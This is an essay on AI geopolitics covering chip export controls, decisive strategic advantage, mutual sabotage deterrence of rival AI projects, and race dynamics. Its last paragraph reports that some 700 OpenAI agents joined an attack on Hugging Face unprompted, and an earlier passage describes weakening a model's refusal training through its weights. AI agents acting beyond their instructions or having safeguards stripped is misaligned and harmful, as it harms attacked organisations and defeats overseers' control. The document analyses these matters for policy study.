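Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments should control advanced AI chips much as they control uranium, by tracking the chips, inspecting shipments and stopping smuggling, possibly with chips that report their own location. The comparison has some merit because advanced chips are physical, expensive and hard to make, and much of their production is in Taiwan.

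The weakness of the comparison is that a model can be used without the chips that trained it. A second bomb requires more fissile material, but anyone who has a trained model can copy it for almost nothing. Inspectors may notice that stolen uranium is missing, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can weaken that training. Anthropic did so with GLM-5.3, and the altered model could still perform most of its normal tasks, according to Kumari. Developers who are behind can also train their models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. But distillation may not pass on every skill, which may explain why Kimi K3 was so much worse at building attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails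 frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Chips still limit who can train the most advanced models and how many copies a country can run. If two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips could run roughly ten times as many AI agents. Controls on chips can therefore preserve a large country's lead in AI research or industry, but they cannot keep a published model away from a criminal who needs only one copy.

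### When a lead becomes decisive

According to Pimpale, Nick Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean the ability to create a permanent world government and dictate the future. Pimpale's own definition is easier to apply. It requires that the leader be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to advance, and that it plausibly have the political will to do so.

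By Pimpale's definition, the United States did not have a decisive advantage between 1945 and 1949. It could not have stopped the Soviet bomb program without a war that its planners did not expect to win quickly and that Truman did not want to fight.

An AI lead might grow over time, as the nuclear lead did not. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that an intelligent enough machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Whoever reached this point first might keep pulling further ahead.

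The effect of faster progress is easy to calculate. If a follower is L months behind and the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every D months, the leader's tasks are

2^(L/D)

times as long as the follower's. UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7. A lag of 8 months, in the middle of its range for 2025, gives a ratio of 2 at the slower rate. A lag of 6.5 months, in the middle of Epoch's newer range, gives about 2.6 at the faster one. The follower was fewer months behind, but the gap in ability had grown. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag stayed at 6.5, the ratio would be about 90.

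The length of a task is a crude measure of power, and the lag might not stay the same. A follower could use its own models to speed up research, or steal the leader's models. Pimpale thinks a decisive advantage is less likely if progress takes months or years, as he expects with current methods, because several projects may then advance together. He also notes that new weapons may need electricity, physical experiments and time to be integrated into existing forces, even if a highly intelligent system designs them.

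Time may be the leader's main difficulty. The United States did not have a large arsenal even after 49 months. Pimpale allows two to five years for building a disarming force, so a lead of six or seven months would have to grow.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may act first. Hendrycks and his coauthors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to gain a monopoly with superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks on the computers training the model and later bomb the data centers. Every leading state would know this, so none would try. Hendrycks and his coauthors think the great powers are already close to this situation.

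The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently. Nuclear retaliation punishes an attacker afterward, while sabotaging a rival's AI project keeps the rival from getting what it wants, which is closer to deterrence by denial. Nuclear deterrence is stable when each side's weapons can survive an attack, whereas MAIM works only if each side's AI projects remain vulnerable. A state that moved its data centers underground would weaken MAIM, much as a nationwide missile defense might weaken nuclear deterrence.

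Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims and estimates how likely each one is if the earlier ones are true:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- China will then carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

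Multiplying the estimates gives about 25 percent. If each estimate were ten points higher, the result would be 39 percent, and if each were ten points lower, 15 percent.

Delaney gives several reasons to doubt that China would act. It might fear American retaliation, or expect to catch up quickly by copying or stealing American models. It would also have no clear moment to strike, because the United States could enlarge its data centers a little at a time, whereas a nuclear attack is a single event. But Delaney argues that uncertainty can also deter, and that China could start with small cyberattacks to show what it would not tolerate.

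The United States might also keep going by using underground data centers or spreading training over many sites. Delaney thinks this would take time and money, which might let China catch up anyway.

Past decisions about whether to attack nuclear programs give mixed support to MAIM. American officials decided against attacking China's program in 1964, while Israel and the United States attacked Iran, which had no bomb, in 2025. MAIM would require one nuclear state to sabotage another's most valuable industry and trust it not to retaliate with something worse. Cyberattacks are the most plausible form of sabotage because states already use them against one another without going to war, but they are also the easiest to recover from.

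MAIM also depends on rivals seeing what is happening inside each other's laboratories. Hendrycks and his coauthors recommend more transparency about data centers, and Delaney notes that supporters might even want AI companies to avoid the strongest security so that rivals could watch. But weak security would also make the models easier to steal, including by groups that nobody can deter.

### Whether racing defeats itself

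*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, China and Russia have a strong reason to attack the American project before it succeeds. Moving faster would also make the project's owners more likely to lose control of the system. If they kept control, a few people would hold enough power to overwhelm democratic government at home.

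They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, racing against a rival at 1, and holding back while the rival races at 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Restraint is better when p is above one half, so a reliable way to check on the rival could be enough to stop the race.

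If racing alone were worth 5, racing would be worth 1 + 4p, which is always more than the 4p from pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each country races whatever it expects the other to do. The conclusion therefore depends on governments believing that winning the race is more dangerous than a shared pause. A government that wanted dominance, or thought the dangers were exaggerated, might not believe that.

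Checking on a rival may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but the models that completed UK AISI's simulated attack were general-purpose products. If more dangerous abilities also emerge in general-purpose models, inspectors would have to judge intentions, as the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants feared they would have to at enrichment plants.

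### Whether an AI leader would hold back

The United States showed restraint from 1945 to 1949 partly because the Red Army could retaliate. A country leading in AI would also have good reason to be cautious with Russia or China, because either could destroy its cities. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would have little means of restraining the leading country.

The reluctance to kill civilians that restrained Truman would be less likely to restrain a president whose country led in AI. A cyberattack that disabled a rival's laboratories might kill nobody, and the government responsible could deny it. A president who would never order a nuclear first strike might order such attacks repeatedly.

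The country leading in AI might promise not to use its advantage to overthrow other governments. Delaney doubts that such a promise could bind it, because a country that nobody can threaten has no outside reason to keep its word. He suggests building the restriction into the AI, which would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government and would block attempts to build a replacement without the same rule. He thinks the United States might be reluctant to accept so strict a limit. He adds that conquest might not be worthwhile even for a country certain to win, since a war with China would divert resources from a booming economy and end profitable trade.

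Truman could also be fairly sure that nobody would use an atomic bomb without his order, because a civilian agency kept the bombs and assembling one took days. Private companies build the leading AI models and have less secure control over them. The research group METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined in, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to.
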